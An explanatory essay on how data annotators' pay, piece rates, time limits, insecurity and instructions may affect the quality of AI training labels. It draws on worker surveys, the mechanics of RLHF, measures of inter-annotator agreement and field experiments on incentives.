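# Whether annotator working conditions affect the quality of AI training data

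## What do data annotators do, and what makes their data good?

Data annotators attach labels, ratings or written examples to data so that a machine-learning model can learn from them. An annotator might draw a box around a pedestrian in a street photograph, decide whether a post counts as hate speech, or pick the better of two chatbot replies. The companies that build the models rarely employ annotators directly. Many annotators are paid per task, work against a timer, and have no guarantee of work next month. Whether those conditions affect the data depends partly on the task and partly on what counts as a good label.

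### The kinds of work

Image labelling is the oldest and most familiar kind of annotation. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan annotator, told the news agency AFP about one task in which annotators zoom in on crime-scene photographs and trace the outline of each wound, so that a model can learn to write autopsy reports (Dawn, *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work*, 2025). In text labelling, for example, an annotator reads "A man is asleep on the train" and then "The man is awake", and marks whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

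Other annotators mark harmful content. For example, a rater at the vendor Telus had to check whether YouTube videos broke the platform's rules. The rater was interviewed for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 study of US data workers by the advocacy group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union of Google employees and contractors.

Chatbots have created two more kinds of work. In one, annotators write the answer a model ought to give to a prompt, such as a request to explain tides to a ten-year-old. In the other, raters compare outputs. Kirn Gill II, who rates Google search results for Telus, told the same researchers that he sees results from two versions of the search algorithm side by side and ranks them by how well they meet the user's needs. Chatbot raters do much the same with two replies to one prompt. Some workers also try to provoke a chatbot into misbehaving. One on the platform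 Outlier had two hours per task to do this.

*Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a course for survey researchers (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), divides this work into annotation proper, which tends to be objective, and human feedback, which tends to be subjective. Some tasks, such as labeling hate speech, don't fit clearly into either category, but the distinction matters for quality. A second person can check whether a box fits the pedestrian in a photograph, but can't look up which of two condolence messages is kinder.

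### From label to model

In supervised training, a model receives an example, such as a photograph, and predicts its label. The training program compares the prediction with the annotator's label and adjusts the model slightly so that its next prediction on a similar photograph will be closer. Over thousands or millions of examples, the model learns whatever patterns predict the annotators' labels, whether or not those labels are correct. If annotators regularly label foxes as dogs, a model that calls foxes dogs will be scored as correct. When annotators write answers, the model learns to reproduce their text in the same way.

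Comparisons are used less directly, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters record which of two outputs they judge better, and these records are called preference data. Developers use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output people would prefer. The chatbot then generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the chatbot towards the answers that score highly. The reward model in effect stands in for the raters on prompts that no rater saw. A rater's habits of judgement, good or bad, can therefore affect the chatbot's answers well beyond the pairs that he or she compared.

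### From developer to annotator

Companies usually get their labels from annotators through at least one vendor. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, written for SOMO, a Dutch research centre that investigates multinational corporations, Silva found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 vendors. Amazon alone apparently uses 18. Silva used only public sources, so the true numbers are probably higher.

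There are two main types of vendor. Outsourcing firms such as Sama and TELUS Digital typically employ or contract workers to deliver a service to a client. Crowdwork platforms such as Clickworker offer tasks to a large pool of remote independent contractors, who are paid per task and only if the client accepts the result. Vendors can also hire workers through other firms. GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary that supplies raters for Google projects, hires some raters directly and others through at least seven staffing firms, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity.

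Vendors set annotators' terms, but they have limited room to do so. Silva found that a single client can account for 14 to 48 per cent of a vendor's revenue. Google accounted for about 30 per cent of the vendor Appen's revenue before ending its contract in 2024. Vendors can pass this pressure on to annotators. One rater on a Google project recalled the man in charge telling staff at a meeting to cut their task times or lose their jobs, because the firm had not yet secured the project.

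### The conditions at issue

Accounts of the work repeatedly mention seven conditions, and AWU-CWA and TechEquity collected figures on all of them. They ran a survey between April and July 2025, after a pilot with union members, and distributed it through social media and worker networks. They received 160 responses from people working for 28 vendors and interviewed 15 respondents for about an hour each.

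| Condition | What it covers | What US respondents told AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
|---|---|---|
| Pay level | Earnings per hour | Median of $15 an hour; 25% relied on public assistance |
| Pay form | Pay by the hour or by the task; pay for waiting and training | 30% received pay for time when no tasks were available; 26% received none for training |
| Time limits | A timer or a target time for each task | 69% had target times, and more than half of those found them often too short for accurate work |
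| Security | The risk of suspension, dismissal or a project's sudden end | 31% had experienced a suspension, 88% of them without pay |
| Instructions | Guidelines and training | 36% found their training ineffective, 15% highly effective |
| Feedback | Whether annotators learn how their work is judged and why a client rejects it | 14% found the metrics for staying in good standing completely clear |
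| Distressing material | Violence, abuse and similar content | 70% had employers who asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content; 62% had no mental-health support from the employer |

These percentages describe only the people who answered the union's call, who may well be unhappier than those who ignored it. The study's headline claim that 87 per cent of respondents regularly get tasks for which they lack training is also loose, because it counts everyone except the 13 per cent who answered "never". It would be fairer to say that 46 per cent, still a large share, get such tasks several times a week or more.

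The lowest-paid annotators can earn far less than the US median. Dawn reported that Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan annotator in Colombia, earns between 5 and 25 US cents per task on five platforms. Outlier, by contrast, was advertising $30 to $50 an hour for experts in biology or coding. Scale AI, which owns Outlier, told AFP that its hourly rates match or exceed the minimum wage wherever it operates.

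How these conditions combine is more informative than any single percentage. The Telus rater who checked YouTube videos might receive one that ran for three hours, with a target time of five minutes. If the rater took ten, the vendor paid for five. The time limit and the form of pay therefore act as one condition, because the pay rule enforces the limit. Job insecurity adds to the pressure. A GlobalLogic contractor, speaking about layoffs, called the target time "the almighty driver". Another GlobalLogic worker had to reach 97 per cent accuracy with almost no training, using guidelines that did not cover many of the chatbot answers that came up.

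Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, found similar conditions in Brazil. Annotators there classified posts and advertisements for Meta through Appen, many of them about politics or the floods that had devastated parts of the country. They earned about 10 cents a post and had to get through 40 posts an hour, which left 90 seconds to check a factual claim. The guidelines were also poor, and workers under this pressure often pasted the question into ChatGPT. In the United States, Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic rater, has described instructions to ask Google's own model, Gemini, instead of spending an hour on independent research. In both cases, a client that believed it was buying human judgement would have received some machine output.

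This evidence shows that annotators report pressure to cut corners, but it doesn't measure the quality of their labels. It also shows why a simple comparison of well-treated and badly treated annotators would not reveal which working condition lowered quality. Going further requires a way to tell good labels from bad ones.

### Accuracy, agreement and validity

When an item has a right answer, quality mostly means accuracy, the share of labels that match the right answer. Vendors estimate accuracy by mixing in gold questions, which are items whose answers are already known. Most items can't be checked this way because nobody knows their answers yet, which is why annotators are paid to label them.

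Dataset builders therefore measure agreement instead, by giving the same items to several people and checking how often their labels match. The raw percentage can be misleadingly high. Suppose two annotators read the same 100 posts, each flag 10 as harmful, and give the same label to 88. If each had flagged 10 posts at random, they would still agree on about 82, because most posts get the label "harmless". Of the 16 posts that at least one of them flagged, both flagged only 4. A standard correction, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement beyond chance (6 points here) by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance (18 points). The result is 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than guessing.

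Even a high kappa shows only that annotators label items the same way. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to such measures, treats agreement as an indicator of reliability that depends on the task, and warns against reading it as an absolute measure of quality. Agreement does not establish validity, which is whether the label measures what it is supposed to measure. Eckman and colleagues give the example of anti-gay tweets, which a mostly straight group of annotators may rate as safe almost unanimously. If the label is meant to capture whether a tweet harms the people it is about, those ratings are wrong despite the high agreement.

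Annotators can disagree without anyone making a mistake. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) separate three sources of labelling error: the difficulty of the item, the stable tendencies of the annotator, and passing lapses from causes such as fatigue or distraction. They add a fourth source of variation that isn't error, which is that two careful people can read the same item differently. They tested this scheme on 500 sentence pairs of the kind described above, each labelled by four annotators. Two months after the first round, the same annotators had judged all the labels, including their own, without knowing whose they were.

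Chew and colleagues first counted any departure from the consensus label as an error. On the scale of their statistical model, error varied most between items, with a standard deviation of 0.74, compared with 0.30 between annotators and 0.22 between trials. When they counted only the labels that annotators had later rejected as their own mistakes, error varied far more between annotators (1.19) than between items (0.05). The exact figures should be given little weight because there were so few annotators, but the reversal suggests that much of what looks like error on hard items is people sticking to a different reading. It also suggests that developers need to define a mistake before judging whether working conditions are to blame.

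Chew and colleagues reanalysed an existing dataset and did not compare different rates of pay or deadlines, so the small figure for trials does not measure how a bad shift affects someone's labels.

### Random and systematic error

Suppose a chatbot answer deserves a 5 on a seven-point scale, and five raters who are each a little careless give it 4, 6, 5, 3 and 7. Their scores average 5. Mistakes like these, which differ from rater to rater and tend to cancel out, are called random errors.

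Five other raters score the same answer but have no time to check its facts, so they go by its confident tone. They give it 6, 7, 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.4. Their error is systematic, so adding fifty more raters with the same time limit would leave the average about the same. Their scores are also closer together than the first group's, so a vendor who screened raters by agreement alone would keep the wrong group.

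Random error also does some harm. It makes a dataset less informative for its size, and Chew and colleagues cite earlier work in which it biased the trained model even though the individual mistakes didn't lean in any one direction. A developer can often reduce the effect of random error by collecting more labels, but if the error is systematic, more labels of the same kind only reinforce it in the model.

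A deadline that all raters share can lead them to make the same mistakes. Statistical models of labelling often treat lapses from tiredness or hurry as random noise, which is reasonable only when the lapses could fall anywhere. In the earlier example, raters have five minutes to review a three-hour video. If the scene that breaks the rules comes in the second hour, every rater who skims the opening will pass the video as clean. If three raters each reviewed twenty such videos this way, all sixty labels would be wrong, and the raters would agree on every video.

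## Does higher pay produce better labels?

In an early experiment, Mason and Watts (2009) found that workers who were paid more did more work but were not measurably more accurate. The experiment ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where clients post small tasks and workers choose which ones to do. Workers had to put jumbled traffic-camera pictures, taken two seconds apart, back in sequence, which is quite hard when traffic is slow (Watts, in a lecture covered by The Penn Gazette). They were paid one of three fixed rates per set of pictures, without knowing that others were paid differently, and could do more sets if they wished. The number of sets they sorted rose roughly linearly with pay.

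Mason and Watts explained this by anchoring, the tendency to judge an amount by the first figure one sees. When they asked workers afterwards what the task ought to pay, the answers were consistently higher than the actual pay and rose with it, according to Yin, Chen and Sun (2013) in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*. The better-paid workers apparently concluded that the task was worth more, so they didn't feel they owed the client extra care. Yin and colleagues also offer the simpler explanation that when the pay per set is fixed, workers earn most by doing each set just well enough and moving on to the next, and a higher rate makes moving on more rewarding too.

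In their second experiment, Mason and Watts had workers find words in a jumble of letters. They compared a piece rate with a quota, which pays only when the worker completes a set. The quota produced better work for less money, so the form of pay affected quality even though the amount had not.

Later studies disagree about whether higher pay improves quality. *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (2021) reports that most found no link between pay and quality, and quotes one team's conclusion that pay rates have "virtually no detectable influence on data quality". *DialCrowd 2.0* (2022), a paper on a toolkit for collecting dialogue data, cites one study in which higher pay clearly improved the data and another in which quality rose with pay up to a point and then fell. Simply counting these results would not be very useful, because the studies differed in their tasks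 and in what workers believed they had to do to get paid.

### Pay when the client can refuse the work

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words. The researchers had planted 20 typos in each article so they could count how many each worker found. Base pay was 50 cents. Some workers got no bonus, some got an extra dollar regardless of performance, and some got the extra dollar only if they found 75 per cent of the typos that other workers found.

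The experiment also varied how secure the base pay was. On Mechanical Turk, work the client rejects earns nothing and lowers the worker's approval rating. Ho and colleagues left half the workers with that risk. They told the other half that finding a single typo would earn them the base pay, and they put the first typo in the opening lines. Crossing the three bonus rules with the two payment rules gave six groups.

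Among workers whose pay was not guaranteed, the quality bonus and the unconditional bonus each added about 1.3 to the number of typos found, a modest gain given that there were 20 in total. The quality bonus cost less, an average of $0.97 per worker against $1.50, because fewer than half of the workers earned it. Guaranteed pay reduced the number of typos found by 1.5 among workers with no bonus and by 1.3 among those with the unconditional bonus. It made no significant difference among workers offered the quality bonus.

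Ho and colleagues explain all of this with one assumption, which is that workers have their own beliefs about how good their work must be to escape rejection. In their model a worker chooses the quality level q that maximises

U(q) = p × Pr(base | q) + b × Pr(bonus | q) − c(q)

Here p is the base pay, b is the bonus, and c(q) is how burdensome the worker finds the effort of producing work of quality q. The two probabilities are the worker's estimates of the chance of receiving each payment for work of that quality.

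Suppose a worker is paid only for accepted work, with no quality bonus. She thinks a quick read has a 70 per cent chance of acceptance and a careful read 95 per cent, and she needs at least 30 cents to make the extra effort worthwhile. At a base pay of 50 cents, reading carefully adds 12.5 cents to her expected earnings, so she skims. At $1.50 it adds 37.5 cents, so she reads carefully. If the client guarantees payment, she earns the same either way and skims whatever the base pay.

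On this account, higher pay improves quality only when workers think they might lose the money if they do poor work. Ho and colleagues use this to explain why earlier experiments found no effect of pay on quality. In some of them, the task was so easy that people did it well for little money, and Mason and Watts had given extra instructions that may have settled workers' beliefs about what was acceptable. This explanation is plausible, but Ho and colleagues inferred workers' beliefs from how they worked rather than asking about them.

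The researchers also checked whether workers were trying harder in return for an unexpected bonus, since people in the proofreading test learned about the bonus only after accepting the job. In a new test, workers decided whether the two images in each of 20 pairs were identical. Those who knew from the start that they would earn $1.50 did better than those paid 50 cents, and about as well as those who accepted 50 cents and then learned they would get an extra dollar, so surprise doesn't seem to explain the gain.

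The guarantee result counts against the simple claim that insecurity lowers quality, because workers whose pay was guaranteed did worse. But the sentence that removed the risk of rejection also told workers that one typo would satisfy the client, so some of the drop may come from the lower standard. Workers also had very little at stake compared with losing a job.

More importantly, the model assumes that better work never reduces the chance of payment. That assumption fails for annotators who expect to lose their jobs if they miss a target time, as some of the Google raters at GlobalLogic did. Working slowly and carefully could put their jobs at risk, so the same fear that made proofreaders read more closely would make these raters skim.

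Some uncertainty about the standard may help. In a follow-up with new workers, Ho and colleagues offered one group a bonus for finding at least 5 typos and another group a bonus for finding 25 per cent of what other workers found. The article had 20 typos, so the two targets were nearly the same, yet the 25 per cent group found 1.9 more typos on average, perhaps because they didn't know how many there were and aimed higher. Workers who had to find 100 per cent to earn the bonus did not find significantly more typos than workers offered no bonus, perhaps because some thought the target was out of reach and gave up.

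The size of the bonus mattered too. Ho and colleagues tested bonuses of 5 cents, 50 cents and $1. The 5-cent bonus had little or no effect, but across the whole range, each extra dollar was associated with 1.4 more typos found.

### Tasks on which effort makes a difference

Higher pay can improve labels only if annotators are able to produce better ones. Ho and colleagues call a task effort-responsive when more time or care leads to a better result. They tested four tasks for this property, checking in each whether, among workers without a bonus, those who took longer did better, and whether a $1 quality bonus raised quality.

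| Task | Longer time and quality | Effect of the quality bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | 0.42 more typos found per extra minute | About 1.3 more typos found |
| Comparing pairs of images | 0.17 more correct answers per extra minute | More correct answers than under any other pay scheme, including a flat $1.50 |
| Copying out handwriting | No significant link | No significant gain |
| Transcribing accented speech | No significant link | No significant gain at any of three bonus thresholds |

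The bonus failed to improve accuracy on the two tasks for different reasons. Workers copied 95.2 per cent of the handwritten words correctly without a bonus, which left little to improve. The bonus may have helped slightly on the harder of the two handwriting samples, where accuracy rose from 92.3 to 93.5 per cent. The speech task left plenty of room for improvement, because workers without a bonus got only 75.4 per cent of the words right, but the bonus still didn't help. A dollar bonus may not make people any better at recognising words in an unfamiliar accent.

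Time and quality are only correlated, and people who take longer may simply be more conscientious. Four tasks are also little evidence for a general rule. The rule is still useful as a practical check, since a client can run a small pilot at a fixed rate and see whether slower workers do better. For the work described earlier, it suggests that pay could help with a long video that a rater would otherwise skim, but not with a biology question that the rater can't answer.

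This condition also requires the client to recognise good work. *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments* notes that the studies in which pay improved performance had objective answers to check against, and warns against applying their findings to work that lacks a clear standard. Careful thought may well help a rater choose the kinder of two condolence messages, but a client would find it hard to tell which raters deserved the bonus.

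### Raises and cuts

Yin and colleagues tested whether a bigger quality bonus gets better work than a smaller one. They gave each worker two tasks in a row. In one version, workers clicked back and forth between two buttons as many times as possible in three minutes. In the other, they looked for five differences between two pictures. Each task paid one cent plus a bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents for reaching a target.

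Workers offered a 32-cent bonus on both tasks did no better than workers offered 4 cents on both. When the bonus changed between tasks, quality rose or fell with it. Workers whose bonus rose from 4 to 32 cents improved by 49 clicks more than workers who stayed at 4 cents. For workers whose bonus fell from 32 to 4 cents, the number of differences they found, out of five, dropped by 0.62 between the first picture task and the second, relative to workers who stayed at 4 cents, even though both groups had the same bonus on the second task.

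That fits the anchoring explanation, since workers seem to have judged the second offer against the first. It also suggests that a vendor who cuts rates during a project could get worse labels than one who paid the lower rate all along. Yin and colleagues recruited nearly 2,500 workers but kept only the 2,000 or so who could say afterwards whether the bonus had changed. The effect across all the workers recruited may therefore be smaller.

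The finding that bonus size alone doesn't matter is weaker than it looks. Ho and colleagues point out that even the smallest bonus was four times the base pay, and that there was no group without a bonus. All four amounts may have been large enough to get people's best effort.

### Checking an AI's suggestions

Annotators now often review labels that a model has proposed, which differs greatly from clicking buttons. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested a bonus for this kind of review with 2,784 US annotators from Prolific, a platform that supplies paid research participants. Each annotator saw ten tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports. Beside each table was a figure supposedly extracted by an AI, and the annotator had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and included deliberate errors.

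All the annotators earned £1.95 for the task. Half could also earn an extra £0.75 if they finished in the most accurate 10 per cent, but the bonus offer made no meaningful difference to accuracy.

The bonus was a weak incentive. If every annotator had an equal chance of winning, it was worth 7.5 pence on average, less than 4 per cent of the pay for the task. In the proofreading experiment, by contrast, the bonus was twice the base pay, and nearly half of the eligible workers earned it. Beck and colleagues suggest that their bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach.

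They also suggest that annotators were already doing their best but lacked the knowledge to do better. Annotators caught 82 per cent of the errors that involved a misspelt or invented number, but only 31 per cent of those that required understanding the definitions in the instructions. Time spent had almost no correlation with accuracy, so by the pilot test above, a bonus shouldn't help on this task. The evidence is mixed, though, because slower annotators were more accurate once the analysis controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and attitudes to AI. Laux and colleagues also found a gain from a bonus for annotation, in an experiment mainly about the clarity of instructions.

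A small change in workload had a clearer effect than the money. Half the annotators had to type in the correct value whenever they marked the AI's figure as wrong, while the rest only had to mark it. Those who had to type made fewer corrections and left more of the AI's errors in place.

They were no less accurate overall than the others, scoring 68 per cent against 66 per cent, and the gap disappeared in the fuller analysis. They missed more real errors but raised fewer false alarms about correct figures, and the two effects offset each other. However, more of the remaining mistakes matched the AI's own, which makes them systematic. A developer who looked only at accuracy would not notice this.

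### Paying people to compare chatbot answers

Recent work on pay for preference raters mostly models how people ought to respond to a bonus. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) model each annotator as having a level of commitment between 0 and 1. In one version of the model, an annotator at 0.8 judges sincerely 80 per cent of the time and otherwise flips a coin. The company can't observe this level, so it uses gold questions to estimate it and pays a bonus if the estimate is high enough.

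In theory, adding more gold questions brings diminishing returns. The loss from being unable to see effort directly shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions, so going from 100 to 400 of them cuts the loss by only a little more than half. Gold questions should also have a clear answer and look like ordinary items. In experiments on Prolific, Liu and colleagues found that questions chosen this way revealed annotators' behaviour better than conventional attention checks. These results support their way of monitoring annotators, but they don't show how much labels improve when pay rises.

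The coin-flip model also covers only random error, whereas the hurried raters in the earlier example erred systematically by favoring the reply that sounded more confident. They could pass every gold question where that reply was also the better one, collect the bonus, and still give biased labels on other questions.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, argue that checking preference labels against experts' works poorly because careful people disagree. They propose checking whether each annotator's own labels are consistent. They illustrate the method with real preference data, but again the bonus exists only in the model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) lists compensation among the conditions that may affect annotation quality. It treats the broader idea, that raters' circumstances distort preference labels, as a plausible hypothesis for others to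 test.

Another way to reward quality when a task has no right answer is to pay workers for predicting what others will say. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared 14 incentive schemes, and workers were most accurate when their pay depended on predicting their fellow workers' answers. This could backfire for preference data, because a rater who prefers the less popular reply would have a financial reason to hide that preference.

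### Who takes the work and who stays

Pay can affect labels by changing how hard current workers try, who accepts the work, and who stays long enough to get good at it. Most of these experiments were designed to measure only effort. In the proofreading test, workers accepted the job before they learned which bonus they would get. Beck and colleagues announced their bonus on the screen just before the task. For the image comparison, Ho and colleagues first recruited a pool of workers and then gave each person access to only one rate, because otherwise most people would have picked the better-paid version. Yin and colleagues randomly assigned workers to a bonus when they arrived. These designs keep differences between workers out of the comparison, but a vendor may raise its rates to attract different workers.

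*The Labor Economics of Paid Crowdsourcing* (Horton and Chilton, 2010) estimated the lowest wage at which people would accept a task, and found that workers responded to the pay but not to how long the task took. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) warns that when pay falls below more people's minimum, the workers who remain may no longer be representative. *A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs* (2021) argues that good workers seek out better-paid tasks, so low-paid tasks lose them. The evidence for this is thin. In one experiment described in *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research*, lower pay slowed recruitment but left data quality about the same.

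Workers' accounts suggest that more pay isn't always better. In *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), a survey of Mechanical Turk workers, respondents' average minimum rate was $13.72 an hour. When asked what makes them try harder, 73.0 per cent chose bonuses and 49.3 per cent chose higher pay. One worker said that extremely high rates make people rush, because they want to finish as many tasks as possible before others take them all. This would be much more of a problem on platforms where anyone can take the next task than on those where each annotator has a fixed allocation.

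Differences in quality between groups of workers can change which group's labels are cheaper. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared crowdworkers with local students on deciding whether "they" refers to one person or several. The crowdworkers' labels cost $40.98 per 100 examples, and the students' cost $68.75. But the researchers had to discard the work of 23 of the 41 crowdworkers, which raised the cost of the crowdworkers' labels to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. The students were also more accurate than the crowdworkers who called themselves experts in English.

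The paper nevertheless reports a lower cost per 100 correct labels for the crowdworkers, at $59.82. That figure must leave out the money spent on discarded work, since 100 correct labels can't cost less than 100 usable ones. The comparison is a good reason to be wary of headline rates, but because the two groups differed in much more than pay, it doesn't show that paying the crowdworkers more would have made them better annotators or attracted better ones.

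None of these experiments could show whether better pay keeps good annotators. Mason and Watts came closest, finding that better-paid workers chose to continue for longer, but they measured this only within a single task. Ho and colleagues' tasks took 8.8 minutes on average, while a vendor's annotators may need weeks to learn a set of guidelines. An experiment would have to follow those annotators for at least that long to test whether higher pay kept the accurate ones.

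## Do piece rates make annotators trade care for speed?

A piece rate pays the same for a label that took two seconds as for one that took twenty, so annotators may hurry. Economists have a well-known theory of when workers will do this, and field experiments on factory work, data entry and envelope packing have tested it with mixed results.

### The multitasking argument

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) try to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they could measure output and their staff would respond to incentives. They argue that most jobs have several parts, and that incentive pay affects how workers divide their attention between those parts as well as how hard they work. If schools pay teachers for their pupils' test scores, teachers may drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and writing. If a factory can count its products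 but can't easily judge their quality, piece rates may lead workers to make more products of lower quality.

Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2013), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, reduce the argument to two kinds of effort, which suits labelling well. A worker chooses e₁, her effort on quantity, and e₂, her effort on quality. The client sees only quantity, so pay can depend only on e₁. The worker maximises

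γ + αe₁ − C(e₁, e₂)

Here γ is her fixed pay, α is the piece rate, and C is how burdensome she finds the effort.

Under a flat wage, α is zero, and she picks the combination of speed and care that she finds least unpleasant. She still works and takes some care, because idleness is boring and she may feel concern for her employer. Once α rises above zero, extra output earns money, so she speeds up until the burden of producing one more unit equals α. By assumption, working faster makes care more tiring (C₁₂ > 0), and care still earns her nothing, so she takes less of it. For each small increase in speed, e₁, care, e₂, falls by C₁₂/C₂₂ times as much, where C₂₂ is the rate at which extra care becomes more burdensome.

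Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder it is to measure one part of a job, the weaker the incentives should be on any part that competes with it for the worker's time. In some cases the best contract is a flat wage.

Annotation meets some of the model's assumptions better than others. A client can count labels automatically but can check only a few of them, especially when the task is to choose the better of two chatbot answers. Annotators trade care for speed on tasks where effort improves accuracy, such as proofreading, but one who hurries through audio in an accent she can't follow may lose little accuracy. The model also assumes that poor work has no later consequences, which fits an anonymous one-off task better than a project where a vendor tracks accuracy and suspends people.

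The same theory may explain why piece rates are common in remote data work even if they lower quality somewhat. Holmstrom and Milgrom predict that employers will rely more on performance pay when people work from home, where it is hard to stop them from doing other things. A client who pays a remote annotator by the hour may not know how much of that time she spent working.

### What a mistake has to cost

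Suppose an annotator earns 1 cent per label. She can label a picture in 5 seconds and be right 75 per cent of the time, or take 10 seconds and be right 88 per cent of the time. In this invented example, the incentive to hurry can be strong because working at the faster speed doubles her hourly pay.

| In one hour | 5 seconds per label | 10 seconds per label |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 720 | 360 |
| Correct labels | 540 | 317 |
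| Wrong labels | 180 | 43 |
| Earnings if every label counts | $7.20 | $3.60 |
| Earnings if wrong labels go unpaid | $5.40 | $3.17 |

Working fast pays an annotator better even if the client finds every mistake and refuses to pay for it. She then earns the most by producing as many correct labels an hour as possible. Taking twice as long on each label would raise her earnings only if it more than doubled her accuracy, which is impossible when her quick labels are right more than half the time.

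To make care worthwhile, the client has to deduct more than the price of the wrong label. Let n be the number of labels she produces in an hour, e the number of wrong ones, q the share of labels that the client checks, and f the deduction for each mistake found, measured in labels' pay. On average she earns the equivalent of

n − q × f × e

labels an hour. Working slowly gives up 360 labels but avoids about 137 mistakes, so with every label checked, it pays only if f exceeds 360/137, or about 2.6. That includes the pay for the wrong label itself. If the client checks one label in ten, each mistake found has to cost about 26 labels' pay.

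A deduction of that size would make an honest worker's income unpredictable. For each hour of her careful work, the client would check 36 labels and find about four mistakes, with a standard deviation of about two due to chance. Since each mistake found would lose her 26 labels' pay, her hourly earnings would have a standard deviation of about 51 labels' pay, while averaging only about 246. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also includes the cost of the higher pay that workers who dislike risk need to accept it.

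A well-designed piece rate can therefore reward care, though not always cheaply. *The Consequences of a Piece Rate on Quantity and Quality* (Heywood, Siebert and Wei, 2013) quotes the economist Edward Lazear on the example of typists. A typist paid only by the page goes too fast, while one who faces a heavy penalty for each error may go too slowly.

### Secret inspections in Chinese factories

Hong and colleagues tested the theory on 126 workers at five firms in Fujian, in south-eastern China, between 2009 and 2012. The workers did simple jobs such as packing alarms or fitting parts into clocks. The firms normally inspected at most 5 per cent of this work and didn't record who had made each item. For the experiment, the researchers hired inspectors who secretly examined every item and recorded each worker's defects.

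After a baseline period, each worker spent about a day with a bonus and about a day without, in random order. Workers earned the bonus for every unit above an hourly target. In one session, they got an extra 0.2 yuan for each clock part beyond 700 an hour. The target was meant to be hard for an average worker but within reach, and the bonus came to roughly 40 per cent of base pay. For the day without a bonus, workers got only a letter thanking them for their hard work.

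In a 2015 version of the paper, Hong and colleagues compare these two days. The bonus raised output by 16.2 per cent and the defect rate by 72.4 per cent. Almost all of these increases came from workers whose base pay was a flat hourly wage. Their output rose by 29.0 per cent and their defect rate by 97.0 per cent. Among workers who already earned a piece rate, output rose by only 3.7 per cent and the defect rate did not change significantly. In their 2018 article, Hong and colleagues also find a significant loss of quality only among workers on flat base pay.

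The percentage increases in defects look more dramatic than the defect rates themselves. Workers on flat pay averaged a defect rate of 1.9 per cent at baseline, 2.4 per cent on the day with only a letter and 3.2 per cent on the day with the bonus. The larger estimates come from regressions on the logarithm of the defect rate, with a tiny amount added to the hourly records that had no defects, about a quarter of the total. Hong and colleagues found that the size of this addition didn't affect their results, but the simple averages better show what a client would notice.

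Hong and colleagues suggest that workers on piece rates were already close to their top speed, so the bonus could hardly make them work faster. These workers' defect rate was also only 0.1 per cent throughout. Their tasks may have been so easy that hurrying did little damage. The low defect rate doesn't show that piece rates made them careful, because the factories gave them different jobs from the workers on flat pay.

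The experiment suggests that raising the rate for annotators who already earn a fixed amount per label might not lower quality much further. It can't show that the existing rate is harmless, because no piece-rate workers switched to flat pay. The clearest warning is for vendors that pay by the hour and then add a bonus for finishing more tasks.

### Piece rates for data entry

The data-entry experiment by Heywood and colleagues is closer to annotation. They recruited 60 students in Shenzhen for a four-week internship typing survey questionnaires into a computer, and 59 finished. A firm had already entered and checked the same questionnaires for another project, so a program could count nearly every mistake.

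For the first seven working days after training, the students earned 50 yuan per three-and-a-half-hour shift and had to meet a minimum output. If a manager checked their work and found mistakes, they received a reprimand and a mark on their record. For the remaining ten days, they earned 1.2 yuan per questionnaire, less a fine if a check found mistakes. The manager checked half the morning shift each day but only a tenth of the afternoon shift.

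| | Errors under fixed pay | Errors under piece rate | Words a day under fixed pay | Words a day under piece rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten checked | 3.54% | 3.69% | 14,200 | 15,900 |
| Half checked | 3.54% | 3.37% | 11,300 | 12,200 |

The piece rate made the lightly checked students faster and slightly less accurate, as the theory predicts, but it made the closely checked students faster and more accurate. In these simple averages, neither change in accuracy is clearly distinguishable from chance, but the difference of 0.32 percentage points between the two changes is.

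That gap may not be entirely due to checking. Heywood and colleagues assigned students to shifts at random, but all the closely checked students worked in the morning, when they may have been less tired. Both groups also worked for piece rates second, after they'd had time to practise. Practice can't easily explain why their accuracy moved in opposite directions, unless the morning students learned faster.

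The fine also seems too small to explain why the closely checked students took more care. A student with an error rate of 4 per cent lost 6 per cent of the day's pay if the manager checked her work, but with a one-in-two chance of a check, the group's improvement saved them only about 0.13 per cent of their pay on average. They may have overestimated the fine, or simply disliked losing any pay for a mistake. With reprimands alone, they had been no more accurate than the lightly checked students and had typed much less.

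The client might still have preferred the lightly checked students, who were less accurate but fast enough to each enter about 1,600 more correct words a day. A client entering text for a rough statistical summary might accept the extra mistakes, while one building a test set for a medical model probably wouldn't.

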